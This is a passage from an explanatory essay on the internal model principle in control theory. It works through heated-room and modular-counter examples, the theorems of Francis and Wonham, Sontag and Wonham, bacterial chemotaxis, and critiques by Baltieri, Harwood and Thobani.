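The theorem also doesn't require the memory to change as the system does. M stays the same from the moment the regulator stores it until the task arrives. This would still be true if S stood for a whole night of weather, because the memory could represent each hour-by-hour forecast with a fixed label. Letting S stand for a week of weather likewise made no difference in the 1970 theorem.

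## Francis and Wonham: exact and robust regulation needs a copy of the exosystem

The linear internal model principle requires something inside the regulator to change in step with the outside world. Neither Conant and Ashby's theorem nor Wentworth's requires this. A plant with a single equation is enough to show why the internal model principle does.

### One plant and four controllers

Let y be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. The goal is y = 0, so y is also the error. The room obeys

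dy/dt = −y + bu + d.

The term −y describes heat passing through the walls, u is the heater's setting above or below its usual level, d is the disturbance, and b is the heater's strength. The designer believes b is 1, but the true value may differ slightly.

Suppose first that d is always 1. Without control, y settles at 1. A controller that uses only the current error, such as u = −9y, turns the equation into dy/dt = −10y + 1, and y settles at 0.1. The error can't settle at zero, because at y = 0 this controller gives u = 0 and the disturbance moves y away from zero. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 only reduces the error to 0.01.

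A controller with a sensor for the disturbance can use feedforward, u = −d. If b is exactly 1, the heater cancels the disturbance and y goes to zero. If b is 1.1, the heater overcorrects and y settles at −0.1. The controller never corrects this error because it doesn't measure y.

For this room, the integral control of the first section becomes

dz/dt = y, u = −z.

The system can settle only with y at zero. The heater's strength, b, affects only whether the system settles, which it does for every positive b. With b = 1.1, z rises to about 0.91, the correction required with the stronger heater. If someone wired the heater backwards, making b negative, the correction would increase the error.

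Now let the disturbance be a sine wave, d = sin 2t. Integral control leaves an oscillation with an amplitude of about 0.55, whereas an uncontrolled room would oscillate with an amplitude of only 0.45. A controller that removes the oscillation has two internal states:

dz₁/dt = 2z₂ + y, dz₂/dt = −2z₁, u = −z₁.

When y is zero, these are the equations of the sine-wave exosystem from the first section, with ω = 2. The controller can then produce a sine wave of the right frequency without any input, and any remaining error adjusts the wave's height and timing. The error goes to zero for every positive b, and z₁ settles to (sin 2t)/b.

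The following table gives the error that remains in each case, or its amplitude when the disturbance is a sine wave.

| Controller | d = 1, b = 1 | d = 1, b = 1.1 | d = sin 2t, b = 1 | d = sin 2t, b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| u = −9y | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Feedforward, u = −d | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Integral | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Oscillator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

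The oscillator is useless against a constant disturbance, just as the integrator is against a sine wave. A controller that adds the outputs of both removes both kinds of disturbance, again for every positive b.

### Poles, zeros and the cancelled disturbance

Engineers usually derive these results with transfer functions, which replace differentiation by multiplication by a variable s. The plant's equation becomes sy = −y + bu + d, or

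y = (bu + d)/(s + 1),

and 1/(s + 1) is the plant's transfer function. In the same notation, the integral controller is u = −(1/s)y and the oscillator is u = −[s/(s² + 4)]y.

The poles are the values of s that make the denominator zero, and they show which signals a system can produce without input. A pole at 0 corresponds to a constant, a pair of poles at ±2i to sine waves of frequency 2, and a pole with a negative real part to a signal that dies away. The zeros are the values that make the numerator zero, and they show which signals the system blocks once initial transients have faded.

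Write the controller as u = −(n/m)y, where n and m are polynomials in s. Substituting this into the plant's equation gives

y = m/[(s + 1)m + bn] · d.

The controller's denominator m is the numerator of this expression, so the loop blocks the signals that the controller could generate on its own. For the oscillator, m = s² + 4, which is zero at s = 2i. For the integrator, m = s, and at s = 2i the fraction is 2i/(−3 + 2i), with size 2/√13, or about 0.55.

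Changing the heater's strength b can't remove the cancellation, because b appears only in the denominator, but it can make the loop unstable. With the oscillator, the denominator is s³ + s² + (4 + b)s + 4, and a standard test shows that all its roots have negative real parts exactly when b is positive.

A controller that contains a copy of the exosystem must also keep the loop stable. S. H. Żak's 2018 teaching handout, *The Internal Model Principle*, gives an example in which the plant 1/(s + 2) must follow a ramp, a steadily rising reference signal. A controller with one integrator leaves a permanent error of 2. A ramp is generated by two integrators in a row, but the controller 1/s², which copies them, makes the error grow without limit. The controller (s + 1)/s² contains the same two integrators and works because the added factor s + 1 stabilises the loop.

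The regulation is also less robust than the last row of the table may suggest, because the controller tolerates errors about the plant but not about the exosystem. If the disturbance is sin 2.1t, the oscillator tuned to 2 leaves an error of amplitude 0.31. Control theorists have therefore developed adaptive methods for unknown frequencies, which *The linear regulator problem for passive systems with strong stability* (2026) traces from ordinary to partial differential equations.

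### The theorem for linear systems

In the general case the plant's state x, the input u, the exosystem's state w and the error e can each contain several numbers:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Pw, dw/dt = Sw, e = Cx − Qw.

The capital letters are matrices, and S has no modes that die away. The next step is to look for a motion of the plant on which the error is always zero. If x = Πw and u = Γw describe such a motion, the matrices Π and Γ satisfy the regulator equations

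ΠS = AΠ + P + BΓ and CΠ = Q.

The first equation ensures that the plant can follow this motion, and the second ensures that the error stays at zero while it does. In the heated room, Π = 0. For a constant disturbance, Γ = −1/b, which is the correction the integral controller reached on its own.

The lecture notes *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle* prove that, under standard conditions, exact regulation is possible if and only if these equations have a solution. They then identify the principle with the appearance of S in the first equation, which is looser than Francis and Wonham's result. A controller that can measure both x and w can apply u = K(x − Πw) + Γw, where the matrix K stabilises the plant. Its designer has used S, but the controller has no internal states and so contains no copy of the exosystem. The feedforward rule u = −d is a controller of this type. It failed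 at b = 1.1 because the correct Γ had changed while the controller still used the old one.

Francis and Wonham required structural stability, which rules out such controllers. Both exact regulation and the loop's stability have to survive small parameter changes of specified types. The controller then needs error feedback and must contain "a suitably reduplicated model" of the exosystem's dynamics, with one copy for each regulated output.

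The controller needs feedback because a change in b changes the input that would hold the error at zero. A controller that receives only the disturbance cannot detect this change, so it continues with the old input. To supply the new input, it has to respond to a signal that reveals the error.

To see why a copy is necessary, suppose the controller obeys dz/dt = Fz + Ge with u = Hz, so that its only input is the error. Once the error is zero, this reduces to dz/dt = Fz. In the long run the controller's state is a fixed function of the exosystem's state, z = Ξw, which means that dz/dt is also ΞSw. Since this holds for every w,

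FΞ = ΞS.

This is the homomorphism condition from the two-clock example, with Ξ as the map. Ξ must also send any two exosystem states that will require different inputs to different controller states, because a controller that receives zero error has no other way to distinguish them. In the heated room, every disturbance requires a different input, so Ξ is one-to-one and the controller contains a full copy of the exosystem.

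This argument keeps the plant's parameters fixed. Even then, a controller that receives only the error needs a copy of whatever generates the necessary input to regulate exactly, and Wonham later based his version for sets and functions on this fact. Structural stability matters when the necessary input happens to be zero. Suppose a plant follows dy/dt = u and must reach a constant target r. The controller u = 9(r − y) brings the error to zero without any internal states, because the plant itself acts as the integrator. If the plant leaks slightly, so that dy/dt = −0.1y + u, y settles about 1% short of the target. Only an integrator in the controller makes the error zero both with and without the leak.

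Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, gave a short algebraic proof that covers this case. For a single loop with plant P, controller C and reference signal θ, it rests on the identity

θ = θ/(1 + PC) + [θP/(1 + PC)]C.

The first term on the right is the tracking error, which must die away. Laakkonen showed that if the controller regulates every plant it stabilises, the expression in square brackets must die away too. Since θ doesn't die away, C must supply its persistent part, so the controller must have the poles of the reference signal. This definition of robustness is more demanding than Francis and Wonham's, which covers only small changes.

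### One copy for each output

A house with two rooms shows why one copy may not be enough. Each room obeys the earlier equation, with its own heater, and the same constant disturbance d = 1 affects both. Suppose a single integrator measures the first room's error and controls both heaters. If both heaters have strength 1, both errors go to zero. If the second heater has strength 1.1, the first room's error still goes to zero, but the second's settles at −0.1. Feeding the integrator the sum of the two errors instead leaves one room about 0.05 too warm and the other about 0.05 too cold. With a separate integrator for each room, both errors go to zero for any positive heater strengths.

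The number of copies therefore depends on how many outputs the controller regulates, even if they all face the same disturbance. Predicting the disturbance would require only one model of it. The controller needs the second integrator because the two heaters may change independently.

In Laakkonen's version for several outputs, the reference signal's persistent dynamics must appear in every element of the controller. The proof uses only reference signals, and Laakkonen warned that the condition may be too strong when there are only disturbances. For example, if the outside air could never affect the second room, that room's controller would not need an integrator.

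Engineers still design controllers this way. *Data-Driven Output-Based Approach to the Output Regulation Problem of Unknown Linear Systems* (2026) describes a method that is "model-free" in the sense that it doesn't need the plant's equations. Its controller still includes one copy of the exosystem for each regulated output.

### A structural copy of very little

The copy is structural because it consists of variables and equations in the controller that an engineer can point to. In a design by E. J. Davison from the same period, one block replicates the exosystem and receives the error, and a second block stabilises the loop. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen showed that even for infinite-dimensional systems, a robust controller can be split into a block containing the internal model and a stabilising controller. However, the block may appear only after a change of variables. If an engineer replaced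 z₁ and z₂ with their sum and difference, the controller would be equivalent, but neither new variable alone would correspond to the disturbance.

Of the five senses of "model" in the first section, the theorem establishes copied dynamics and most of what a model in use requires, since the error corrects the copy and the controller's action depends on the copy. The copied dynamics are often very simple. For a constant disturbance, the whole model is the equation dz/dt = 0, and any quantity that stays constant when left alone satisfies it. Critics object that this makes models too easy to find.

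The controller also doesn't record the disturbance itself. In the heated room, z settles at d/b, so a disturbance of 1 with a heater of strength 1 gives the same z as a disturbance of 2 with a heater of strength 2. Someone who knew z would know the correction being applied, but would also need the heater's strength to work out the disturbance.

The copy contains nothing about the plant. The integral controller works for a heater of any positive strength, so its design depends only on the sign of b. Plants that are harder to control need a more elaborate stabilising part, which may depend on many of their properties, but the theorem doesn't require that part to be a model of the plant. The copy also contains nothing about the world beyond the signals. A controller needs the same 24-hour oscillator to cancel a daily temperature cycle whether the heat comes from the sun or a neighbour's oven.

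Neuroscientists often use "internal model" to mean a model of the body that predicts the effects of the brain's own commands. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, place these models outside the principle because they receive copies of the control signal instead of the error. The argument for such models starts from the delay in sensory feedback. A professional baseball player has about half a second to hit a ball, and human visual processing alone takes a tenth of a second or more, so corrections based on current sight would arrive late. Experiments support this kind of model. In one that Bin and colleagues review, people moved a handle in the dark and then reported where they thought their arm was. Their errors fitted an estimator that combined a prediction with feedback from the body, but not one that used feedback alone. This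 result is not evidence for the internal model principle, because the principle did not imply it.

In discussing the nervous system, Bin and colleagues also write that perfect tracking of an exosystem's signals implies an internal model of the exosystem. They leave out robustness, and without it, or an assumption that the controller receives only the error, this doesn't follow. For example, the feedforward controller regulates perfectly at b = 1 but has no internal states.

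Linearity matters too. In a linear plant, a sine wave of frequency 2 calls for a correction of the same frequency. Suppose instead that the disturbance enters the room's equation as d³. Since

sin³ 2t = (3 sin 2t − sin 6t)/4,

the heater must now supply a wave of frequency 6 as well, which the exosystem never produced. What the controller has to reproduce is the input that keeps the error at zero, and in nonlinear systems this depends on the plant as well as the exosystem. Bin and colleagues report a further limit from their own earlier work. If a nonlinear plant may change in arbitrary ways, no controller with finitely many state variables can keep the error at exactly zero. For such plants the linear theorem's demand for exactness and robustness together is one that no ordinary controller can meet.

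### Sontag: signal detection instead of robustness

Francis and Wonham assumed that the system was already divided into a plant, which may change, and a controller, which may not. If the integrator in the heated room's controller leaks, so that dz/dt = y − 0.01z, a disturbance of 1 leaves an error of about 0.01.

An engineer can say which part is the controller, but a biologist studying a cell usually can't. Structural stability is also hard to test in a cell. A structurally stable bacterium would still adapt perfectly after someone added arbitrary direct connections between the chemicals outside it and the signals to its motors. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, therefore dropped the requirement of robustness and the division of the system into a controller and the rest.

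Another condition must replace them, because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly against every signal and needs no model. Sontag required signal detection, meaning that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output. More precisely, the input must appear in some derivative of the output, and its coefficient there must never be zero.

With integral control, the room as a whole obeys dy/dt = −y − bz + d. The disturbance appears in the first derivative of y with coefficient 1, so the condition holds. With feedforward and b = 1, the disturbance cancels out, leaving dy/dt = −y, and the condition fails. With feedforward and b = 1.1, the equation becomes dy/dt = −y − 0.1d, so the condition holds but the system no longer regulates against the disturbance. Feedforward therefore doesn't meet both of Sontag's conditions for any value of b.

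The main step of the proof supposes that y stays at zero. Its derivative is then also zero, so 0 = −bz + d, or d = bz, which means the system's own state reproduces the disturbance. In general, Sontag takes the lowest-order derivative of the output that contains the input, sets it to zero and solves for the input. The solution depends only on the state variables that remain free when the output is zero, and these variables form the internal model.

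The theorem covers systems with one input and one output in which the input enters linearly, although the rest of the system can be nonlinear. The exosystem must keep returning close to each state it has been in, which allows it to generate constants and sine waves but not ramps. This ensures that for each possible input there is some motion on which the output stays at zero. Two further conditions guarantee coordinates that separate the internal model from the rest of the system. Linear systems always satisfy them, but Sontag called them "quite strong" for nonlinear ones. Under these conditions, the system contains a subsystem whose only input is the system's output and which can generate every signal in the class.

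"Contains" again means that the subsystem appears after a change of coordinates, and this can matter a great deal. Bin and colleagues discuss a common biochemical circuit, the incoherent feedforward loop, in which a stimulus u promotes the production of two substances, x and y, while x suppresses the production of y:

dx/dt = αu − δx, dy/dt = βu/x − γy.

If the stimulus doubles, y rises at first. Then x doubles as well, and y returns to its resting level y₀ = βδ/(αγ), which doesn't depend on u. A diagram of this circuit shows no feedback, since y has no effect on x. Yet the combination z = αy − β log x satisfies

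dz/dt = αγ(y₀ − y),

so z integrates the error, exactly as in integral control. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*, a study of another bacterium, treats this loop as an alternative to integral feedback. Both descriptions are mathematically correct. By Sontag's definition, a circuit without any visible feedback contains an internal model that receives the output.

However, the circuit would fail Francis and Wonham's test for a fixed target. If β rises by 10%, so does y₀, and the output then returns to this higher resting level instead of the original one. In the room with integral control, a change in the heater's strength does not change the target.

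### Bacterial chemotaxis

The best-known biological case is chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria such as *E. coli* towards attractive chemicals. A sudden change in the concentration of an attractant changes the activity of a signalling protein that influences the bacterium's motors. If the concentration then stays constant, the activity returns to its earlier level, at which the bacterium moves at random. The cell meets Sontag's requirement of signal detection because it responds to changes and ignores the constant background.

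Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained this return as integral control. Earlier theoretical and experimental work by Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had shown that the adaptation stays precise after dramatic changes in protein amounts and reaction rates. This is evidence of the robustness that Francis and Wonham's theorem requires, although cells are not linear. According to Bin and colleagues, the bacterium stores the accumulated error in the methylation of its receptors (small chemical groups attached to them).

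Sontag worked through a model of the same system with two variables, the concentrations of receptors with and without attractant bound to them. Binding moves receptors from one group to the other without changing the total, so the attractant's concentration drops out when the two equations are added. What remains is

dB/dt = y,

where B is the total and y is the gap between the resting activity and the actual activity. B is an integrator of the error. Sontag pointed out that the theorem wasn't needed here, because anyone who has the equations can find the integrator directly. Its use would be in ruling out proposed mechanisms before biologists know the equations.

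The bacterium regulates against constant concentrations, so the theorem implies only that it contains a model of a constant. A memory that holds its value is enough. The bacterium need not represent where the food is or how it spreads.

Even this limited conclusion depends on exact adaptation. To integrate an error, a cell needs a molecule whose production depends on the output and whose removal rate doesn't depend on its amount. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* gives the example of a molecule broken down by an enzyme already working at full capacity. If removal speeds up as the molecule accumulates, the integrator leaks. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough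 for a cell.

Near-perfect regulation doesn't require an integrator. In the heated room, the leaky integrator leaves an error of about 0.0099 when the disturbance is 1. The rule u = −100y leaves exactly the same error and has no internal states.

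## Wonham's general version: sets, functions and a controller that runs by itself

Francis and Wonham's proof depends on matrices, and Sontag's depends on derivatives. Wonham (1976) needed only a set of states and a rule that gives the next state, so his version applies to a traffic light or a computer program as well as to a motor. In a note of 2018, Wonham divided the principle into two assertions:

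1. Error feedback and exact regulation together imply an internal model.
2. Structurally stable exact regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model.

The first assertion can be proved in a few lines, but it assumes the feedback. The second is meant to explain why a good regulator would have feedback.

### Two counters

Suppose a disturbance D steps through 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again. The controller's state, c, is also one of these four numbers, and the outcome is

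Z = D − c.

All sums wrap around after 3, as on a clock with four hours, so 0 − 3 is 1. The goal is Z = 0. At each step D goes up by 1 and the controller's next state is

c′ = c + 1 + Z.

If D starts at 0 and c at 3, the first steps are:

| Step | D | c | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller matches D after one step from any starting point, because c + 1 + Z equals D + 1, which is the next value of D. From then on Z is 0 and the update is c′ = c + 1, so the controller keeps counting in step with D even though its only input is a constant zero.

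### The conditions

Let X be the set of states of the total system (exosystem, controller and plant together), α the rule that gives the next state, and γ the map that picks out the controller's part. In the example, X contains the 16 pairs (D, c), α sends (D, c) to (D + 1, D + 1), and γ sends (D, c) to c. The plant has no state of its own here, but the proof still works because it doesn't require a sharp distinction between plant and controller.

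*Internal stability* means that the exosystem eventually determines the state of everything else. In lecture slides from 2022, Wonham compared the exosystem to an orchestra and the rest of the system to a passive audience. Formally, a one-to-one map i places the exosystem's states inside X and preserves their dynamics. Every trajectory eventually enters the set of these states, called the global attractor, and stays there. In the example, i(D) = (D, D), so the attractor consists of the four pairs with c = D, and the system reaches it within one step from any of the 16 pairs.

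*Exact regulation* means that the attractor lies inside the target set K, the set of states with zero error. The two sets coincide in the example, but K is usually larger. In the heated room with integral control, the temperature can pass through the right value while the integrator's value is still wrong. That state belongs to K, but the system leaves it immediately.

*Error feedback* means that inside K the controller's next state depends only on its present state. If x and x′ are both in K and γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)). The controller responds to the error, so when the error is zero nothing from outside drives it. Harwood writes in *The Internal Model Principle*, his Alignment Forum explainer of the theorem, that this condition had long looked to him like the opposite of feedback, since the controller seems to ignore its surroundings. The counter meets the condition because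 c′ = c + 1 whenever Z = 0. Outside K its next state depends on D, which is how it corrects itself. From c = 1, it goes to 1 if D is 0 and to 3 if D is 2.

*Detectability* means that different states on the attractor produce different sequences of controller states. Someone who knew the rule α and watched only the controller could therefore work out the starting state of the whole system. In the example, observing c once is enough to do this.

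The proof also requires every controller state to occur somewhere in K. The counter satisfies this, since K contains a pair for each value of c. Harwood preferred to treat the requirement as a definition, counting only the states the controller uses inside the target set as controller states.

The theorem assumes internal stability and doesn't show how a designer could achieve it. The ramp example in the previous section showed that adding a copy of the exosystem can make a loop unstable. In 2022 Wonham still listed stabilising such loops in the general setting as one of the problems left to solve.

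### The proof in three steps

The first step is to find the rule g that the controller follows when left alone. For any controller state c, choose a state x in K with γ(x) = c and let g(c) = γ(α(x)). Choosing a different x would give the same answer, by error feedback. So for every x in K,

g(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)),

and no other rule satisfies this equation.

The second step is to show that g copies the exosystem's rule, f. The attractor lies inside K, so the equation holds for every state x = i(e), where e is a state of the exosystem. Because i preserves the dynamics, α(i(e)) = i(f(e)). Writing h(e) for γ(i(e)), the controller state that accompanies e, gives

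g(h(e)) = h(f(e)).

This is the homomorphism condition from the two-clock example, and in the linear theorem it took the form FΞ = ΞS.

The third step is to show that the copy is complete. Suppose two different attractor states had the same controller state. By error feedback, their next controller states would also be the same. The system would still be on the attractor, so the argument would repeat and the two sequences of controller states would agree forever. Detectability rules this out, so the map h is one-to-one and the controller contains a full copy of the exosystem.

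Only the third step of the proof needs detectability. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether D is odd or even, so Z is the remainder when D − c is divided by 2. A controller with two states can regulate this outcome by alternating between 0 and 1. It behaves identically whether D started at 0 or at 2, so detectability fails, but the first two steps still hold. The controller tracks whether D is odd or even but doesn't distinguish between values that are both odd or both even, just as the 12-hour clock doesn't distinguish between morning and afternoon.

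Wonham pointed out that we can drop the condition if we replace the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges the states that the controller never distinguishes. Here that merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, and the controller is a full copy of the merged exosystem. In the extreme case, the controller has a single state, and so does the merged exosystem. The theorem is still true, but the model holds no information about the original exosystem's states, much like the regulator in Conant and Ashby's theorem that always plays 0.

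### Two controllers with the same rule

The rule α lists which state follows which, but not how the controller computes its next state. A second controller could read D from a sensor, add 1 and store the result. Its next state would be D + 1, which equals c + 1 + Z. The two controllers therefore have the same α, and both meet every condition of the theorem.

If we cut the input wires, so that every signal reads 0, the first controller keeps counting 0, 1, 2, 3, while the second stores 1 at every step. Only the first meets the copied-dynamics condition from the first section, but both contain an internal model by Assertion 1.

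The error feedback condition is therefore weaker than it sounds. If each controller state occurs with only one state in K, the condition holds whatever the controller measures. Ruling out the second controller requires an argument about what happens when the plant changes.

### How robustness produces feedback

Suppose the plant adds a fixed number m to the disturbance, so that

Z = D + m − c.

The designer doesn't know m, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and neither controller has a sensor for it. The controller that uses the error still reaches zero error after one step, because c + 1 + Z is now D + m + 1. The controller that measures D still stores D + 1, which leaves a permanent error of m.

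Consider any controller that can read D and Z and remembers c. When the outcome is right, c equals D + m. To keep it right, the next state must be D + 1 + m, which is c + 1. Depending on m, the same c can occur with any of the four values of D. A controller that works for every m must therefore move to c + 1 whenever Z is 0, whatever its sensor for D reads. Its next state at zero error then depends only on c, so a robust controller must have error feedback in Wonham's sense.

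Wonham's proof of Assertion 2 generalises this argument. He divided the parameters into three independent groups, for the exosystem, the plant and the controller. Let e be a state of the exosystem, with p and c the accompanying states of the plant and the controller. Changing the parameters replaces these with R(e), S(p) and T(c). Regulation has to remain exact, and Wonham's diagrams then give

next controller state from [R(e), S(p), T(c)] = T(next controller state from [e, p, c]).

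R and S appear only on the left-hand side. If the exosystem's and plant's parameters vary while the controller's stay fixed, the right-hand side doesn't change, so the controller's next state doesn't change either. Wonham then assumed "rich parameter perturbation", meaning that such changes take the exosystem and the plant through all their states. The controller's next state therefore depends only on its own present state, and Assertion 1 gives the internal model.

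Taken literally, this assumption is too strong. If the exosystem and the plant could each be in any state, independently of one another, with the error still zero, the target would exclude nothing. In the heated room, zero error fixes the plant's only state, the temperature, so no permitted change can move it. But the argument also works under a weaker assumption, that the changes cover every combination of exosystem and plant states that has zero error. This holds in the counter example if Z is the plant's state. The weaker assumption makes Assertion 2 plausible, but the assertion still depends on how many kinds of change the controller has to handle. If m is always 0, the controller can keep relying on its sensor.

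The permitted changes also leave the rules of the exosystem and the controller unchanged. R moves the exosystem to a different state under the same rule, so D can start from 2 instead of 0, but it cannot switch to counting in twos. If it did, the controller would move to D + 1 while the disturbance moved to D + 2, leaving an error of 1 at every step. The linear controller had the same weakness when the frequency of the disturbance changed from 2 to 2.1.

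Wonham illustrated the idea with Mark Twain's memoir of learning to pilot a Mississippi steamboat. Twain's teacher told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one he could see. The river wanders, and Wonham took its "shape" to be any one trajectory of the exosystem, since a perturbation only shifts the pilot to a neighbouring trajectory with the same dynamics. The theorem doesn't cover a different kind of change, such as a new channel cut through a bend.

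### A model of the environment or of the whole system?

Baltieri and colleagues rebuilt Assertion 1 from four assumptions to find out which of them are needed. The first divides the total system into environment, plant and controller, the second requires successful regulation, and the third makes the controller autonomous once regulation has succeeded. From these three, they proved that the controller models the whole coupled system on its attractor, including the plant and the controller itself. The controller's state is a simplified version of the total state and evolves consistently with it.

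Baltieri and colleagues needed a fourth assumption to conclude that the controller models the environment, namely that each state of the environment on the attractor occurs with exactly one state of the total system. Wonham had made this part of internal stability. Baltieri and colleagues called the assumption "quite strong" and found it hard to motivate in practice.

The counter with an offset shows what changes without it. Let m be a state of the plant that can start at any value and then never changes, like the position of a stuck valve. The total system now has 64 states (D, m, c), and its attractor has 16, those in which c = D + m. The controller still regulates exactly and counts by itself. But c = 0 is compatible with every value of D, so c determines D + m but not D. The map from D to c in Wonham's theorem no longer exists, because the same D now occurs with four different values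 of c.

If the heater's strength, b, counts as an unknown state of the plant, the same is true of the heated room's integrator, which settles at d/b.

For a stable linear loop with fixed parameters, however, the fourth assumption is easy to justify. The effects of the plant's and controller's starting states die out, and in the long run the exosystem's state determines the states of both. The assumption becomes doubtful when the plant has a lasting memory of its own, as many machines and all organisms do. One could keep Wonham's conclusion by moving m into the exosystem, since his "convenient fiction" can include any constant the designer likes. If one then merges the states with the same D + m, the controller is again a full copy of the exosystem. But this defines the environment as whatever the controller tracks, which makes the claim that the controller models its environment much less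 informative.

Baltieri and colleagues also stressed that the map they call a model belongs to a designer's description of the two systems. The theorem doesn't identify a mechanism inside the controller as the model. Their definition allows a Bayesian reading, in which each controller state stands for a set of possible states of the world.

### Noise and tolerance

Most real controllers have to keep an outcome within a margin despite noise. Baltieri and colleagues pointed out that the autonomy assumption fails in this case, because a controller has to react to noise while the outcome is still acceptable, or the outcome will soon drift out of the margin.

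Suppose that D occasionally stalls, repeating its value for one step, and that an error of one step in either direction is acceptable. The original controller stays within this margin because its next state is always one more than the last value of D, so it is either right or one step ahead. But it does so only by responding to Z inside the target set. A controller that ignored Z and just counted would be two steps ahead after two stalls, which is outside the margin.

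With the margin, the controller doesn't need to count at all. Consider the rule

c′ = c + Z.

This sets c to the last value of D, so the controller is one step behind when D advances, right when D stalls, and always within the margin. When Z is zero the controller stands still, so it contains no copy of the counting. It works only because the margin is wide enough for the speed of the disturbance. If D moved two steps at a time, this controller would always be two steps behind and would fail. In the heated room, too, a high-gain rule without internal states was good enough when the error didn't have to be zero.

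Harwood's post *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) makes the related point that in many real control systems the error gets small but never reaches zero. Even in the heated room, the error approaches zero without reaching it, whereas the finite version of the theorem requires the system to reach its attractor after some number of steps. Harwood considered treating small errors as zero and nearly autonomous controllers as autonomous, but he doubted that this would work for every system, because in a chaotic one the rounded-off errors could grow until they mattered.

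Randomness is a further obstacle, because a deterministic controller that runs by itself cannot stay matched to an environment that changes at random. It has to keep observing the environment. Harwood noted that the good regulator theorem and its extensions allow for random environments, but their regulators only respond to the environment's state and do not copy its dynamics.

There is work on approximate versions for the related problem of estimating a plant's state from measurements. A system that does this is called an observer. Trumpf (2022), in *A Non-Linear Internal Model Principle for Observers*, presented an approximate principle for sets and used it to show that, for a class of nonlinear systems that describe motion, any observer whose estimates converge contains a full internal model of the plant. This is less surprising than it would be for a regulator, because an observer's whole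 task is to reproduce the plant's state, while a regulator only has to keep an error at zero.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

One reader of *The Internal Model Principle* suspected that the theorem was trivial and reduced it to three one-to-one correspondences. Since the system is deterministic, its present state corresponds to its whole future. By detectability, that future corresponds to the future sequence of controller states. By autonomy, that sequence corresponds to the controller's present state. The total state therefore corresponds to the controller's state, and the reader asked whether the theorem simply assumed its conclusion.

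Harwood replied, "That sounds about right." He added that Wonham also claimed that the assumptions hold naturally when a controller is doing its job, and were not chosen just to produce the result. Harwood thought this claim had several problems of its own.

The reader's account of the logic is correct, and the counter example shows how little regulation contributes to it. Take a controller with the rule

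c′ = c + 3 + Z.

This controller settles two steps away from D, so Z is always 2 and the controller never achieves its goal. After the first step, however, it counts by itself, and D can be worked out exactly from its state. If the target set were Z = 2, it would satisfy every condition of the theorem. Its model of D is as good as the successful controller's, because the chain of correspondences does not depend on whether the outcome is desirable. Thobani and Harwood have used the same weakness to argue that rocks and clocks would count as models.

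Regulation gives a reason to expect autonomy, because a controller driven only by the error runs by itself once the error stays at zero. Assertion 2 extends this reason to controllers with other sensors, provided that they have to keep working under enough kinds of change. Wonham's assumptions are therefore natural for exact, error-driven, deterministic controllers, including the linear ones for which he and Francis first proved the principle. They are much less natural for a system that learns, or that keeps observing while it succeeds. Wonham wrote that the principle represents only a "primitive" intelligence, and he left adaptation and learning as open questions.

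Harwood found no error in the proof but thought it emphasised the wrong half of a controller's behaviour. He considered it more important that a controller should *not* be autonomous outside the target set, because it has to steer there. The theorem does not describe how it steers. The rule g describes the controller only while the error is zero, so the model does not include the counter's correction of its initial mistake, shown in the first row of the table.

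## Thobani and Harwood: both theorems call too many things models

By Wonham's definition, the counter in the previous section that always missed its target by two steps contained as good a model as the one that hit it. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that such a definition is too loose and makes this case against both theorems. Harwood reached a similar conclusion in his post on seven ways to improve the principle.

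Thobani makes a triviality argument, which shows that a proposed definition also covers cases that plainly don't belong. Anyone who accepts such an argument can look for a better definition, give up the concept, or keep the definition and accept that the concept is broader than it seemed. Thobani looks for a better definition, while Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial.

The definition of "model" matters because people cite the theorems for strong conclusions. In one of Thobani's examples, a 2013 article, Seligman, Railton and colleagues used the good regulator theorem to argue that the brain must build and use a model of its environment, by which they meant something that lets a person imagine possible futures. A 2020 paper advising new graduate students in robotics cited both theorems as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

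### Golf balls and bicycle springs

For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is a model of a system if its actions are a function of the system's states. Thobani's counterexample is a golf green sloped so that every putt ends in the hole. The system is the hole's location, and the regulator's action is the angle of the putter. Every angle works, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one, say 63 degrees. Like the regulator that always plays 0, this one counts as a model, although it carries no information about the hole's location.

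Thobani took two criteria for an internal model from Wonham's 2018 note. The controller must run by itself, and the exosystem's states must map one-to-one to the controller's. A controller that meets both also meets Conant and Ashby's criterion, so a counterexample to Wonham's definition is also a counterexample to theirs.

Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the terrain under the front wheel, the plant is the frame and the controller is the spring. Regulation succeeds when the ground is level. Thobani supposed that each change in height is half the previous one until it is small enough to count as zero, so the ride ends on level ground. If each height corresponds to a different spring length, the spring's sequence of states matches the terrain's, and both criteria hold. But the ground pushes the spring into each new length, and a spring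 taken off the bicycle would not keep changing length to match the terrain.

The physics of this example is doubtful. A spring on level ground carries the same weight at any altitude, so it would settle at the same length on a high plateau as on a low one. A live video of a clock is a better example. The picture always matches the clock, and because the clock is regular, each picture determines the next. The video meets both criteria, but if someone unplugs the camera, the picture stops following the clock.

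A defender could exclude both the spring and the screen by requiring that the exosystem not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replied that people who cite the principle would then have to check whether the brains and robots they study meet this condition. He also argued that the stricter definition still covers a rock.

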